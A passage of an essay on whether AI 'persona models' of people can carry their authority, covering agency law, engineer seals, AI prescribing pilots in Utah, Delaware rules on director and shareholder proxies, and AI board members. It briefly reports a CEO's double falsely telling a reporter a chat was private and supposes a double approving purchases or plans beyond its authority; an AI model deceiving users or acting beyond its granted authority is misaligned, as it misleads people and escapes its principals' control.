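If the firm has set no written limit, Moreau's authority depends on her job and on what the firm has accepted before. If she has bought machines at this price for years and the firm has always paid, she has implied authority to buy two more. Whether she may let a program choose them is a separate question between her and the firm. If the firm knew that the double had approved three earlier orders and paid for them without complaint, it would struggle to argue that it never agreed. Those payments would also strengthen Harlan's position by giving it reason to think that the double's emails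 were valid approvals. But a midnight email accepting a ten-year contract for $4 million would be so unlike the earlier orders that a careful supplier would telephone to check.

On Wednesday, Moreau reads the email and tells Reyes that the double got it wrong. Executives have already disowned their doubles' answers when less was at stake. Dara Ladjevardian runs Delphi, a company that makes such doubles. Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) reports that when a reporter asked his double whether Ladjevardian could read their conversation, it answered that the chat was private. Ladjevardian himself said that he could read it, and that the double's answer was probably a "bug".

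Calling Tuesday's email a bug would not help Moreau much. If the email bound the firm, the contract already exists, and backing out on Wednesday is a breach. Telling only Reyes achieves even less, since apparent authority lasts as long as the supplier can reasonably believe in it. Moreau has to tell Harlan that the double can't approve purchases, which would protect the firm from being bound by later emails but wouldn't cancel any contract Tuesday's email created.

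If the email did not bind the firm because Harlan knew about the limit, the firm can disown it, provided that it behaves consistently. But if the compressors arrive anyway, and someone with the power to spend $80,000 learns what happened and puts them to use, the firm has ratified the purchase. This means that it has approved the purchase afterwards and must honour it, including paying the price, as if it had authorised it from the start.

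Moreau is not normally a party to the contract herself, because Harlan knew that it was dealing with her firm. But if she purported to bind the firm without the power to do so, she may owe Harlan compensation, unless Harlan knew that she lacked it. The double owes nothing in any of these versions. (Blame for any harm that follows is a separate matter.)

The form of the approval can matter too. American courts usually enforce a sale of goods for $500 or more only if there is a signed record, and an email in Moreau's name can count as one. If the double had spoken to Harlan by telephone instead, even in a perfect copy of her voice, Harlan might have had trouble enforcing the contract.

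### When the executive leaves

Moreau resigns in June to join a competitor, and Jonas Weber takes over as head of operations. The spending authority came with the post, so it passes to him. Moreau's double still has eight years of her emails and approvals, and it still predicts what she would do.

On the day of the handover, Weber takes over Moreau's authority but has no record at the firm from which to build a persona model. If the firm leaves Moreau's double running until Weber's is ready, it will be relying on the judgement of someone it no longer employs. This might also defeat the purpose of the change. If the firm hired Weber to lease machines instead of buying them, Moreau's double will go on recommending purchases. Its builder can truthfully report that it still matches 92% of her past decisions, but that fidelity is now a fault because the firm no longer wants decisions like those.

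Moreau's departure ends her actual authority at once, but it doesn't by itself end her apparent authority with a supplier who has dealt with her for years and doesn't know she has left. If her double is still answering that supplier's emails in July, the firm is sustaining the supplier's false belief that she can act for it. The firm would have a weaker excuse than one whose former manager placed an order without its knowledge, because it could have switched the double off.

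Some companies are planning to keep doubles of people who leave. The sports company Salomon built an AI persona of its chief executive, Guillaume Meyzenq, partly to preserve his vision and knowledge in case someone else takes over. When Eadicicco wrote about it in 2025, about 40 employees had access, and new hires used it most. The Straits Times mentions a start-up, Sensay, that plans to make AI versions of departing employees, which could stay on as a sort of consultant.

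Advice is a sensible job for such a model. Weber, who arrived last week, may well want to know why Moreau stopped using a supplier, and her double might find the email that explains it. He can ignore its opinion about what to do next. But staff who have taken instructions from Moreau for eight years may give her double's view more weight than his, especially if it still has her name and voice.

Weber could also adopt the double as his own tool. With the firm's agreement, he might let it approve replacement parts for existing machines, where he doesn't object to Moreau's habits. Those approvals would then be his, and he would be responsible for them. But a plain list of approved parts and prices might work better, and Weber could change it in an afternoon.

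## Sign-off by a model of an expert

Jonas Weber could adopt his predecessor's double as a tool because a firm can let a person or a program spend its money. But the firm doesn't decide who is allowed to certify that a structure is safe. If the new compressors are to stand on a raised steel platform, the local building office may require plans with a licensed engineer's seal, and the firm's board can't authorize a program to supply that seal.

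An expert may have two kinds of authority. Epistemic authority means being worth believing. An engineer is more likely than her client to be right about steel, so the client has a reason to adopt her opinion. Licensed authority comes from a licence or a post, and it lets an expert sign documents that building offices, pharmacies or courts will accept. An engineer whose licence has lapsed can't seal a drawing, however much she knows about steel. This is why Estlund's objection that being right doesn't make anyone boss applies to experts.

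A persona model can carry some of an expert's epistemic authority, because it can pass on what she has written and apply it to new questions. But it will usually deserve less belief than she does. Suppose she is right on 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and her model gives the answer she would give on 80 of them. On the other 20 it contradicts her, so it is right only where she is wrong. It therefore gets between 75 and 85 questions right. The underlying language model may contain information that she lacks, but her reputation is no reason to believe the model when it uses that information to improve on her answers.

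### Experts' doubles as advisers

Companies already sell tools for making such models, and experts mostly use the models to give advice. The Star's *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to the AI me* describes Lennybot, the AI double of Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a popular product management podcast. Lennybot has about 100 conversations a day. When a reporter asked it about launching a peanut brittle company for children, it argued that the real customers were the parents. Alisa Cohn, an executive coach, used to refer people who couldn't afford her fee to her podcast and book, and now also sends them to her double. At Harvard Business School, students on an online course can add professors' doubles to a group chat about the students' start-up ideas.

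Dara Ladjevardian, whose company Delphi supplied the software for Lennybot, compares a double to a book as a way for people to experience someone's mind. The comparison is fair on the question of authority, since a book on coaching cannot sign off on anything. But a book contains only what its author chose to publish, while a double gives advice the expert has never seen.

Some clients have refused to deal with an expert's double. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 Harvard students a year, offered his double for student meetings and found that "they actually want to meet me". Adam Dorrell, a software executive, trained a double on about two million words of his material and thought the result was like magic, but his plan to have it answer potential customers' questions didn't succeed. Mark Thomas, the consultant whose own double has decision rights, told IT Brew that such models aren't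 yet ready to deal directly with clients. These anecdotes don't show that the doubles gave bad advice. A student may go to a professor's office hoping for an introduction to an investor, which even an excellent imitation can't provide.

The best argument for experts' doubles is that good judgement is scarce and most people never get any of an expert's time. The Star's *China's overstretched healthcare looks to AI boom* (2026) reports that the double of Duan Tao, a well-known Shanghai obstetrician, had 160,000 patients within half a year on the health app AQ. Three minutes with each would take Duan 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. One woman consulted the double throughout her first pregnancy, and it settled a disagreement with her husband over cooking wine in food. Her alternative for a question like that was probably a search engine, and a double could be better than a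 search engine without being as good as Duan.

The likeness can also lead patients to overestimate the doctor's involvement. The app shows the real doctor's photograph and offers simulated phone calls in an AI copy of the doctor's voice, according to a critique published by BMJ. A patient who hears Duan's voice could easily think Duan has reviewed her case. Zhang Wenhong, a leading Chinese specialist in infectious diseases, warns of a longer-term problem. If AI becomes the default, he says, doctors without systematic training will lose the ability to judge its conclusions. Future doubles would then have fewer good experts to copy.

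Duan's AI double cannot prescribe medicine, and Duan thinks humans should keep the final decision. This limit matters little for advice about cooking wine, but it matters more when a patient needs a prescription or a client needs a plan with a professional's seal.

### What an engineer's seal certifies

In North Carolina, an engineer may not sign or seal a document unless she was in responsible charge of the work. In July 2025 the state's licensing board, the Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, explained how this applies to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. The engineer must have direct control of the work, oversee all the data that goes into the AI, and be able to reproduce the AI's output without it. She must also be able to change or reject the work while it is in progress, and she remains fully responsible for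 it however much the AI contributed.

Suppose Helen Marsh, a structural engineer in the state, has a persona model built from twenty years of her calculations and comments on other people's drawings. A junior colleague gives it the plans for the compressor platform. The model recommends thicker bolts, as Marsh usually does, and then approves the revised plans. If the colleague applies her seal, the building office will falsely conclude that Marsh directed work she has never seen, even if the platform is safe.

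Marsh might instead apply the seal herself, on the grounds that the model nearly always agrees with her. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) describes a similar case, in which a chief engineer with too many projects to review every design in detail sealed plans because he trusted the staff he had hired. The society's ethics board defined responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision", and found that he should have a part in establishing the design concept. Some of his staff were at least licensed, whereas Marsh would be relying on an unlicensed program.

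The requirement to reproduce the output is especially awkward for a persona model. If ordinary software calculates that a beam can carry four tonnes, Marsh can check the figure by hand. A persona model's approval is a prediction of what she would conclude if she reviewed the plans. She can reproduce it only by reviewing them herself, so she no longer needs the approval by the time she can lawfully rely on it.

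California tests responsible charge partly by questioning. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 16 § 404.1*, the engineer who signs must be able to answer questions from competent colleagues about the design criteria, methods of analysis, choice of materials and similar matters. The questions are meant to establish that the engineer made the decisions, or reviewed and approved them, and knew enough to do so. Marsh's answers are evidence of that because people rarely know a project in such detail without having worked on it. A good persona model of Marsh might answer all the questions fluently, but it can generate plausible reasons for a decision she had no part in, so its answers are not evidence that she was involved.

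A vendor couldn't solve the problem by insuring the model against mistakes either, because under the Californian rule, responsible charge does not refer to financial liability. The rule is meant to ensure that a competent person makes the decisions that keep a platform standing, whereas insurance would pay for the platform after it collapsed.

The same regulation covers an engineer who becomes unavailable before a project is finished, which is when a firm would most want a model of her. Another licensed engineer may take over if he exercises the required control, accepts responsibility for the engineering decisions and can answer the questions himself. If Marsh retires, her successor could ask her model why she chose a particular steel, but he would have to decide for himself whether that reason was good enough.

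Marsh can still use the model while she works. Zana Raybon, who directs Florida's engineering board, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something that an algorithm produced. In California, at least, an engineer may review technical recommendations from others, provided that, before the work goes ahead, she decides whether they apply. The model could list the faults Marsh usually looks for, which could help when she is tired, and she would still do the review herself.

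### What a doctor's prescription certifies

In an April letter about a pilot that lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that even renewals should be left to licensed practitioners. It said that each refill requires somebody to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure that the medicine still works.

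A persona model of a doctor who has renewed a patient's blood-pressure tablets twelve times will confidently predict a thirteenth renewal. If the patient is now pregnant, acting on that prediction could be dangerous, because some common blood-pressure drugs can harm a fetus. A better model would question the patient first and might well stop the tablets. That would be much of what the board describes, but the model still wouldn't hold a licence.

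China's national rules on online medicine strictly prohibit using AI to generate prescriptions, according to Mok's *Implementing Rules for Overseeing Online Diagnosis and Treatment* (2022). Hunan province repeated the ban in 2025, according to Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China's Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025). Global Times reports that trial rules in Beijing also bar AI software from posing as a doctor or replacing one in diagnosis and treatment. All of these rules would apply to Duan's double even if it resembled him more closely.

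### How Utah lets an AI prescribe

In October 2026 Utah allowed an AI that doesn't imitate any particular doctor to issue initial prescriptions for acne, a small part of the power that Duan's double lacks. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the service, which is from the company Nolla Health and has three stages of physician review. The AI treats only adults and prescribes only medicines applied to the skin. It doesn't treat severe acne, and it has to choose from treatment plans approved in advance (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

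The AI gains autonomy in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before the patient receives it. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) specifies that two physicians do so independently. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, physicians review only a sample of cases (weekly according to ASCO AI in Oncology, 10% each month according to ABC News), plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has referred to a human. To reach the next stage, the service must meet targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must give written approval.

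A fidelity test would instead measure how closely a model matches the person it imitates, as it would have with Moreau's purchase requests. If a dermatologist gives nearly everyone the strongest cream available, a persona model of that dermatologist would pass by doing the same. Utah's reviewers, who look at each patient's case, would object to many of those prescriptions, and the model would never leave the first stage.

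Utah's target also measures agreement with people, and doctors can share a mistake. But the Doctronic pilot also counts patient outcomes, which a comparison with one doctor's old records leaves out, and its reviewers rate how risky each disagreement is. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with one another. This comparison is more informative than a percentage alone, for the same reason that a persona model's accuracy is more informative alongside the person's own test-retest consistency.

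The staged route also limits authority to the tasks at which the AI has succeeded, whereas a claim to authority based on likeness to an expert has no such limit. Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians must check Doctronic's first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew drugs in that class on its own. Good decisions about cholesterol tablets therefore don't count towards permission to renew antidepressants.

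The evidence so far is modest. If 100 patients have no serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 500 patients, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. Acne creams seldom cause serious harm anyway, so a clean record with them proves little about judgement in harder cases. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into that pilot, states that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

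Utah's medical board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, and asked the state to suspend it. At a meeting in March, several members called the pilot essentially practising medicine without a licence, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The board may be right about the danger, but the legislature had given another office the power to waive state rules for such trials. It is less clear whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal requirements.

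The resulting authority is narrow. Nolla's contract with the state, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months, covers only the services in the company's proposal, and is expressly not an endorsement by the state. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's output causes.

Officials are considering long-term options, and one in the presentation to the medical board would license AI much as states license physicians. The federal drug regulator would evaluate the AI's training, the AI would complete a "digital residency" under state supervision, and enforcement would continue after licensing. A persona model of a famous dermatologist could apply, but it would have to complete the residency itself, however well she did in hers. Her name would mainly help it attract patients.

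## A director's vote in the boardroom

A company director needs no licence. Shareholders elect her, and she has one vote on the board that manages the company. Delaware, which Mojica notes in *AI In The C-Suite* is the legal home of about 68% of Fortune 500 companies, doesn't let her choose anyone else to cast that vote. If it did, a persona model that decides as she would might seem the obvious choice. Delaware law does let the board as a whole delegate much of its work.

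Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. This excludes companies and software, so a persona model can't hold a board seat. Whether it could vote on a human director's behalf is a separate question, which a Delaware court answered for human substitutes more than a century ago.

### A voice as well as a vote

The Kehoe Stenograph Company never really started business, but by 1915 two groups each claimed to control it. One group relied on the minutes of an October 1913 board meeting at which the company agreed to issue 40,000 shares for some patents. The minutes listed a director named Waples as present, but he had stayed away and signed them afterwards.

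In *Lippman v. Kehoe Stenograph Co.* (1915), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a board meeting was invalid and explained why a director can't vote by proxy. The usual reason was that an agent can't pass on powers that others have given him. The judge saw a deeper reason in the directors' relationship with one another. Each is entitled to the others' "judgment, experience and business ability", and to "not only the vote, but the voice" of those who make up the meeting. An absent director's later agreement with the result doesn't make up for his absence, even if he learns every word that was spoken.

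This reasoning applies however a substitute would vote. When Clara Lindqvist's twin, Anna, took her chair, the shareholders could complain that they had never elected Anna. Under *Lippman*, Clara's fellow directors can complain too, because they have lost the chance to question Clara and change her mind. Pai (2019), in *Does Delaware Corporate Law Permit Director Proxy Voting?*, lists three later decisions that confirm the rule, the most recent from 2016.

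Some directors say nothing at meetings and their votes still count, but they hear the discussion before they vote, and colleagues can question them. The law has also removed most of the hardship of attending. Section 141(i) lets directors take part by telephone or video as long as all participants can hear each other, so Clara could vote from her hospital bed.

Section 141(f) lets a board act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing or electronically. This is consistent with a right to hear one's colleagues, because any director who wants a discussion can refuse consent and so force a meeting.

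A persona model could join the call in Clara's absence and raise the objections she usually raises, which her colleagues might find useful. But it doesn't need a vote to do that. Clara also wouldn't hear her colleagues' replies, so the model could only predict whether they would have persuaded her, and Zhang and Ma's tests suggest that models are poor at such predictions.

### What a board can hand over

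A large company's board can't vote on everything, so directors can let officers and employees sign contracts, hire staff and buy equipment. They can also pay bankers, engineers and lawyers for advice. Section 141(c) lets a board create committees, even of a single director, and give them most of its powers. For companies formed since July 1996, a committee can't change the bylaws or approve, on the board's behalf, matters that shareholders must also vote on, such as most mergers.

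Under Delaware law, only another director may fill in for an absent committee member. The substitute therefore already sits on the board and owes the company a director's duties. A persona model can't be a committee member for the same reason it can't be a director.

Delegation becomes abdication when directors hand over a core decision and bind themselves to accept the result. Vice Chancellor Laster collected the main cases in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024). In a 1949 case, a board agreed to swap shares with another party and let an appraiser set the ratio within upper and lower limits. The court rejected the arrangement because the directors had committed the company before seeing the appraisal. In a 2001 case, a board lawfully used an exchange ratio recommended by a financial adviser because the directors could still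 refuse it.

The power to refuse also explains two other results. One board gave away too much authority when it let two officers sell all of the company's assets for any price above a minimum. Another board was free to hire a firm to manage its company's investments because it could cancel the contract at any time.

Delaware's legislature has since relaxed part of this. A board may now approve a merger whose price depends on facts outside the agreement, including a decision someone makes later. The board could perhaps tie the price to a program's output, but the directors would have to adopt that formula themselves.

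A board may also abdicate without formally giving up its authority, if overruling someone becomes too expensive. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a shareholder argued that the board of DSC Communications had abdicated through its contract with its chief executive, James Donald. The contract put him in charge of general management and let him leave with large payments if he judged in good faith that the board had interfered unreasonably. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed with the shareholder, because nearly every business decision limits a board's later choices. In its example, a board that has decided to make bricks has less freedom to make bottles.

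But the sum can be too large. Laster cites a 2023 case in which a chief executive could claim up to $1 billion if a third of the board changed, and the judge let the challenge go ahead.

The cases suggest fairly clearly that a board could ask a persona model of a founder for its view of every acquisition, or let it approve small purchases that an officer could approve, as long as the board can overrule the model and switch it off. They also suggest that a shareholder would have a strong case against the arrangement if the board promised to follow the model on acquisitions, or agreed to pay the model's builder $500 million each time it didn't.

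### A founder's veto

Ken Moelis obtained something close to such a promise from his investment bank. The day before its shares began trading, the bank signed an agreement that required his written consent for 18 kinds of action, covering nearly everything a board does. In the 2024 decision, Laster struck down the consent requirements because they left the directors free to do only what Moelis wanted. He noted that Moelis could have obtained most of what he wanted through the bank's charter, its founding document.

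After that ruling, the legislature quickly changed the law to let a company grant a shareholder consent rights of this kind by contract, effective August 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026). In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision, holding that the shareholders had waited nine years and sued too late, according to Reynolds's *Delaware high court finds investor pact suit delay fatal* (2026). The court found the terms at most voidable, meaning that a court could have set them aside after a prompt challenge, and not void from the start. It did not decide whether they had been lawful, according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*.

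A founder with a consent right could let a persona model answer the board's requests for consent. The natural-person rule probably wouldn't stop him, because he would hold the right as a shareholder under a contract, not as a director. The directors would still vote, but a program might in practice decide what they could vote for. However, the new law concerns promises the company makes and doesn't let a director delegate her own vote.

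### When a director's model advises, drafts or votes

Suppose Clara sits on a seven-member Delaware board that is about to decide whether to buy a competitor for $60 million. She has a persona model built from fifteen years of her notes, emails and votes.

Clara may ask a model of herself for advice, such as which parts of a 400-page file she would normally question. Other people may also consult a model of her. Birchall (2026) reports in *Bots in the boardroom* that some executives are experimenting with digital replicas of colleagues to rehearse difficult board discussions. Rehearsing with a replica gives it no authority. But a chief executive who rehearses against a model of Clara may learn to word a proposal so that she doesn't ask her usual question about debt. Her colleagues would then lose some of the benefit of her scrutiny, even though she was in the room.

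Advice from a model may also leave Clara more exposed to liability if the purchase fails. Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees, committees and carefully chosen experts. Mojica notes that the protection for outside expertise covers a "person", and that every case so far has involved information from humans. She also thinks it is unclear whether the protection applies when a human expert has relied on AI.

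Losing this protection doesn't make Clara liable, since courts presume that directors act properly when they make business decisions. But a persona model of Clara is an especially poor fit for section 141(e), because the section protects a director who relies on someone with relevant expertise, and the model only predicts what she herself would think.

Drafting raises fewer problems if Clara reads what she signs. The model can draft her questions, a note of dissent or a written consent. Section 141(f) lets a director sign a consent that takes effect when a stated event happens, up to 60 days later. Clara could, for example, consent to the purchase from the day a regulator clears it. She might try to stretch this rule by naming her model's recommendation as the event. That may fit the section's wording, but the model would then make the judgement that *Lippman* reserves for her, and a court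 would probably treat the arrangement as a disguised proxy.

Suppose Clara misses the meeting and the chair lets her model vote. The other six directors split three to three, and the model votes yes. A resolution normally needs a majority of the directors present, so this one fails with three votes out of six, even if the minutes record it as passed. If the directors had split five to one in favor, it would have passed without the model's vote. The model can't count toward a quorum either. A board with seven seats normally needs four directors present, so it would not have a quorum with three directors and the model.

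Pai advises a company that has counted proxy votes to hold a properly attended meeting and ratify the decisions. Until it does, shareholders may challenge them. The seller might still be able to enforce the contract under the rules on apparent authority, and the company would then have to buy a competitor its board never validly agreed to buy.

The ban on proxies does much less to stop a director from attending every meeting and always voting as her model recommends. A promise to vote that way is invalid. In a 1956 case, *Abercrombie v. Davies*, shareholders arranged for eight directors to vote as any seven of them agreed, or as an arbitrator decided if they couldn't agree. The judge called this "clearly illegal" for Ralph Davies, who had personally agreed to vote that way. But if a director follows her model out of habit, her votes count, and a shareholder would find it very hard to prove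 that she had stopped using her own judgement.

### Proxies in a limited liability company

Delaware's ban on directors voting by proxy applies to corporations. In a limited liability company (LLC), which its owners can organise largely as they like, managers may vote by proxy unless the company's agreement provides otherwise. A dispute about a hotel business shows how clearly a manager must grant a proxy.

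Phillip McNeill Jr. founded McNeill Investment Group and ran it through a board of three with his chief executive, Christopher Ropko, and his chief operating officer, Thomas Burdi. In return for their seats, both men signed a letter in June 2023 promising to "vote in the same manner" as McNeill. The company then tried to raise $100 million but raised only $900,000. In October 2024, without calling a meeting, McNeill told Ropko by telephone that he was removing both men. In November he signed a written consent of the board for himself and on behalf of both men, and backdated it to October.

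In *Ropko v. McNeill* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2026), Vice Chancellor Fioravanti held that the removals were invalid. A proxy has to appoint an agent, but the letter contained only a promise about how Ropko and Burdi would cast their own votes. The judge assumed without deciding that the promise was enforceable, but it still didn't let McNeill vote on their behalf.

McNeill also argued that a meeting would have been futile. The judge answered that a board must follow its procedures even when the result seems predictable, because one member may persuade the others. A meeting would have given Ropko and Burdi a chance to argue for their jobs before anyone voted.

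This is a serious problem for treating a prediction as a vote. McNeill had a signed promise about how the two men would vote, which is stronger evidence than any fidelity score, but he still couldn't count their votes as cast.

Clear wording would have changed the outcome. The law firm Reed Smith advises managers to state explicitly that they are appointing an agent if they want to create a proxy. A manager might appoint Jonas Weber until the end of the year to cast her vote on hotel sales below $5 million. Weber could then consult her persona model, or even follow it every time, if the appointment allowed that.

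Naming the model itself as the proxy is more doubtful, because the Delaware Court of Chancery treats a proxy as evidence of an agency relationship, and American law recognises only persons as agents. The owners could try to avoid the problem by agreeing that a sale goes ahead whenever a named program approves it. This might work, whether or not the program imitated anyone, because Delaware's policy is to give LLC agreements the greatest possible effect.

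### Substitutes in Britain and carried votes in Germany

Other countries are less strict about absent directors, so *Lippman* can't be the only workable rule. In a UK public company that uses the government's 2008 standard articles of association, a director may appoint an alternate to take part in decisions while she is away. The alternate can be a fellow director or anyone else the board approves. The standard articles for private companies don't provide for alternates, but a company can add such a provision.

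With the board's approval, Anna could therefore vote in Clara's place. But under those articles an alternate counts as a director, answers for her own acts and is not the agent of the person who appointed her. Anna would have to vote for what she thought best for the company, even if she knew Clara would disagree. The board might accept her because she is so like Clara, but she would be doing the job badly if she only imitated her sister. A persona model can only imitate, and it can't answer for its acts.

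German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The Stock Corporation Act requires supervisory board members to be human beings and doesn't let them appoint deputies or have others do their work. However, an absent member may send a written vote through another member, who is only a messenger and has no say in its content.

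German law thus lets a member vote without hearing the discussion, which *Lippman* does not, but the vote must still reflect her own judgement. If she has voted in writing to buy a company for €40 million and the seller raises the price to €45 million during the meeting, her vote doesn't cover the new proposal. A persona model would be most useful then, because it could predict whether she would pay the higher price. But anyone who used the prediction to fill in a new vote would be acting as her deputy, which German law forbids.

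### SKAI

In 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI called SKAI a seat on its board with voting rights. SKAI doesn't imitate any director. Birchall reports that, according to the fund's chief executive, SKAI cast a vote on every item when it first met with the board. Kazakhstan's financial regulator, however, considers the appointment illegal. A recent filing describes SKAI's place on the board as a pilot.

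The fund's experience so far is weak evidence about whether an AI should vote, because when an AI votes with a large majority, the fund could leave its vote out of the count without changing the result. The serious test would come if SKAI broke a tie. Anyone who lost by that one vote would have a reason to challenge the decision and could use the argument the regulator has already made.

Mark Freebairn, who leads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, knows of other boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, though he calls this "very uncommon". Lloyds Banking Group reportedly uses an AI agent to plan agendas and do analysis before meetings, but the agent has no vote. In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors and senior executives, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make.

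### The case for AI directors

Some legal scholars want the law to allow AI directors, partly because AI could be more independent of management than human directors are. Companies appoint independent directors to oversee management, but those directors often owe their seats to management and move in the same social circles. Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* proposes giving AI systems votes as independent directors because software has no personal ties or career interests.

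Jack Resnick, a Stanford law student, defends the proposal in an article for ECGI, a corporate governance institute. His main example is the payments company Block, whose board approved paying about $300 million for Tidal, a struggling music service. Tidal belonged to Jay-Z, a friend of Block's head, Jack Dorsey. The court called the deal terrible by all accounts but dismissed the shareholders' suit, since friendship alone isn't a disabling conflict of interest under Delaware law. Resnick answers the objection that AI has biases too by arguing that the fair comparison is with human directors, whose biases, such as loyalty to a friend, are harder to find and correct.

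This is a good argument against complacency about human boards, but it doesn't support using persona models. A faithful model of Dorsey's friendliest director would also approve the Tidal deal. If a company wants an AI director because it has no loyalties of its own, it should avoid one built to reproduce somebody's loyalties.

An AI director's independence is less certain than Resnick suggests, even if the AI imitates nobody. Somebody has to select the system, and Resnick himself argues that a director's dependence on management begins with selection. Brian Stafford, whose company Diligent makes software for boards, told Birchall about a chief executive who said, half-joking, that he would replace a couple of his directors with AI at once. "I want to make them nervous," the chief executive said. A director that management can buy, configure and replace is not obviously more independent than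 one who is friends with the chief executive. Whoever controls the software's updates could also change how it votes.

Another critic, Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ, points out that the law can't hold a bot personally responsible and that nobody can vouch for it as fit and proper to sit on a board. Freebairn worries that directors will defer to a tool that few of them understand, producing a new kind of groupthink. Pippa Begg, who runs Board Intelligence and sells AI software to boards, expects AI to interrupt meetings and disagree with directors one day, but calls giving it a formal vote "a dangerous leap". Her distinction fits the reasoning in *Lippman* well. A board can let an AI contribute to discussions without giving it a vote, and the directors remain free to ignore it.

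Kelley (2026), in *Codifying Command*, argues that the natural-person rule is outdated and that AI should serve alongside human directors with full power to decide. Until the law changes, she suggests giving an AI a power of attorney, placing it inside a company that serves as its legal "wrapper", or delegating decisions to it through the bylaws.

In a Delaware corporation, none of these routes looks likely to produce a valid director's vote. A power of attorney from a director would be a proxy, and directors can't vote by proxy. A company can't be a director, even if software makes its decisions. Section 141(a) requires a company to use its charter, not just its bylaws, to move the board's powers elsewhere. These methods have a better chance in an LLC, where a company can serve as manager and the owners write most of the rules. The proposal to change the law is more straightforward, but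 a legislature would have to decide who pays when an AI director breaches a duty.

### Bills to ban AI directors

In the United States, by contrast, Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. As introduced, it would also bar them from serving as a director, officer or manager of a company and void any such appointment. The bill will lapse if both chambers haven't passed it by the end of the legislative session in December 2026. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 enacted laws against recognising AI as a legal person, but neither law specifically bans AI directors.

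A ban like Ohio's would add little for directors in states that already require them to be human, as Delaware does. It could matter more for officers and LLC managers, whom Delaware's rule doesn't cover. Under such a ban, an LLC whose owners wanted a founder's persona model as its manager would have to look for another state. The ban would not affect Clara, who could still consult her model before each meeting and vote as it suggested.

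## A shareholder's vote and a citizen's vote

Clara Lindqvist can't send her twin, Anna, to vote in her place as a director. But if Clara also owns shares in the company, Anna may vote them for her, whether or not the sisters think alike. A shareholder's vote is attached to her property, and she may generally use it in her own interest, while a director must vote for the good of the company. Delaware does place some duties on controlling shareholders. Under *Lippman*, Clara's fellow directors have a right to hear from her before she votes on the board, but other shareholders have no such right before she votes her shares. Letting someone else decide how to vote her shares therefore wrongs nobody, so a persona model could more easily gain influence over them than over her board seat.

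### Proxy rules during a shareholder's life

Section 212 of the corporation title of the Delaware Code gives a shareholder one vote per share, unless the company's charter sets a different number. It also lets her authorise "another person or persons" to act for her by proxy. To do so, she need only sign a document or send an electronic message from which the company can determine that she gave the authorisation. The proxy expires after three years unless it provides for a longer period.

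Clara can normally revoke a proxy before the holder uses it, for example by giving a later one to somebody else. In Colorado, according to Counsel Stack, notice of the revocation has to reach the company before the proxy holder acts. The holder usually acts at the meeting itself, so Clara would often have weeks to correct a proxy she had sent too soon.

Under Delaware law, a proxy is irrevocable only if it states that it is and only while it is "coupled with an interest", meaning that the holder has a stake of their own to protect. A lender who has taken Clara's shares as security might ask for such a proxy. A persona model has no such stake because it owns nothing and has lent nothing, so Clara could overrule her model the day before the meeting even if she had announced that its choices were final.

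### Can software hold a proxy?

Section 212 requires a proxy holder to be a person, which is the same obstacle as for an LLC manager's proxy. The Delaware Code's general definition of a person may not be complete, but it lists only human beings and organisations of human beings, so a court would probably not count a program as a person.

That leaves two ways to use a persona model. Clara could appoint the company that runs it as her proxy, since a proxy holder, unlike a director, doesn't have to be human. The company would then be her agent, and she could sue it if it ignored her instructions.

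The simpler way is for the model to fill in Clara's proxy card, the form on which a shareholder names a person to vote for her and marks how to vote on each item. That person then votes as marked. If Clara reads the card before sending it, the vote is clearly hers. If she lets the model send cards all spring without checking them, the votes probably still count, because she authorised the messages and American law treats the program as her tool. Unlike a director, she has no duty to exercise her own judgement.

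### AI representatives for fund investors

Most small investors don't receive proxy cards for the companies they partly own, because they invest through funds. The fund is the shareholder, and its manager votes. Some managers now offer pass-through voting, which lets investors influence how the fund votes their portion of the shares, usually by picking a policy from a menu. In Vanguard's pilot, only 2% of eligible investors opted in. The low uptake is understandable because, as Levine (2026) points out in *The AI Will Vote the Shares*, the owner of a diversified portfolio faces hundreds of questions a year, and almost none of them matter to her financially.

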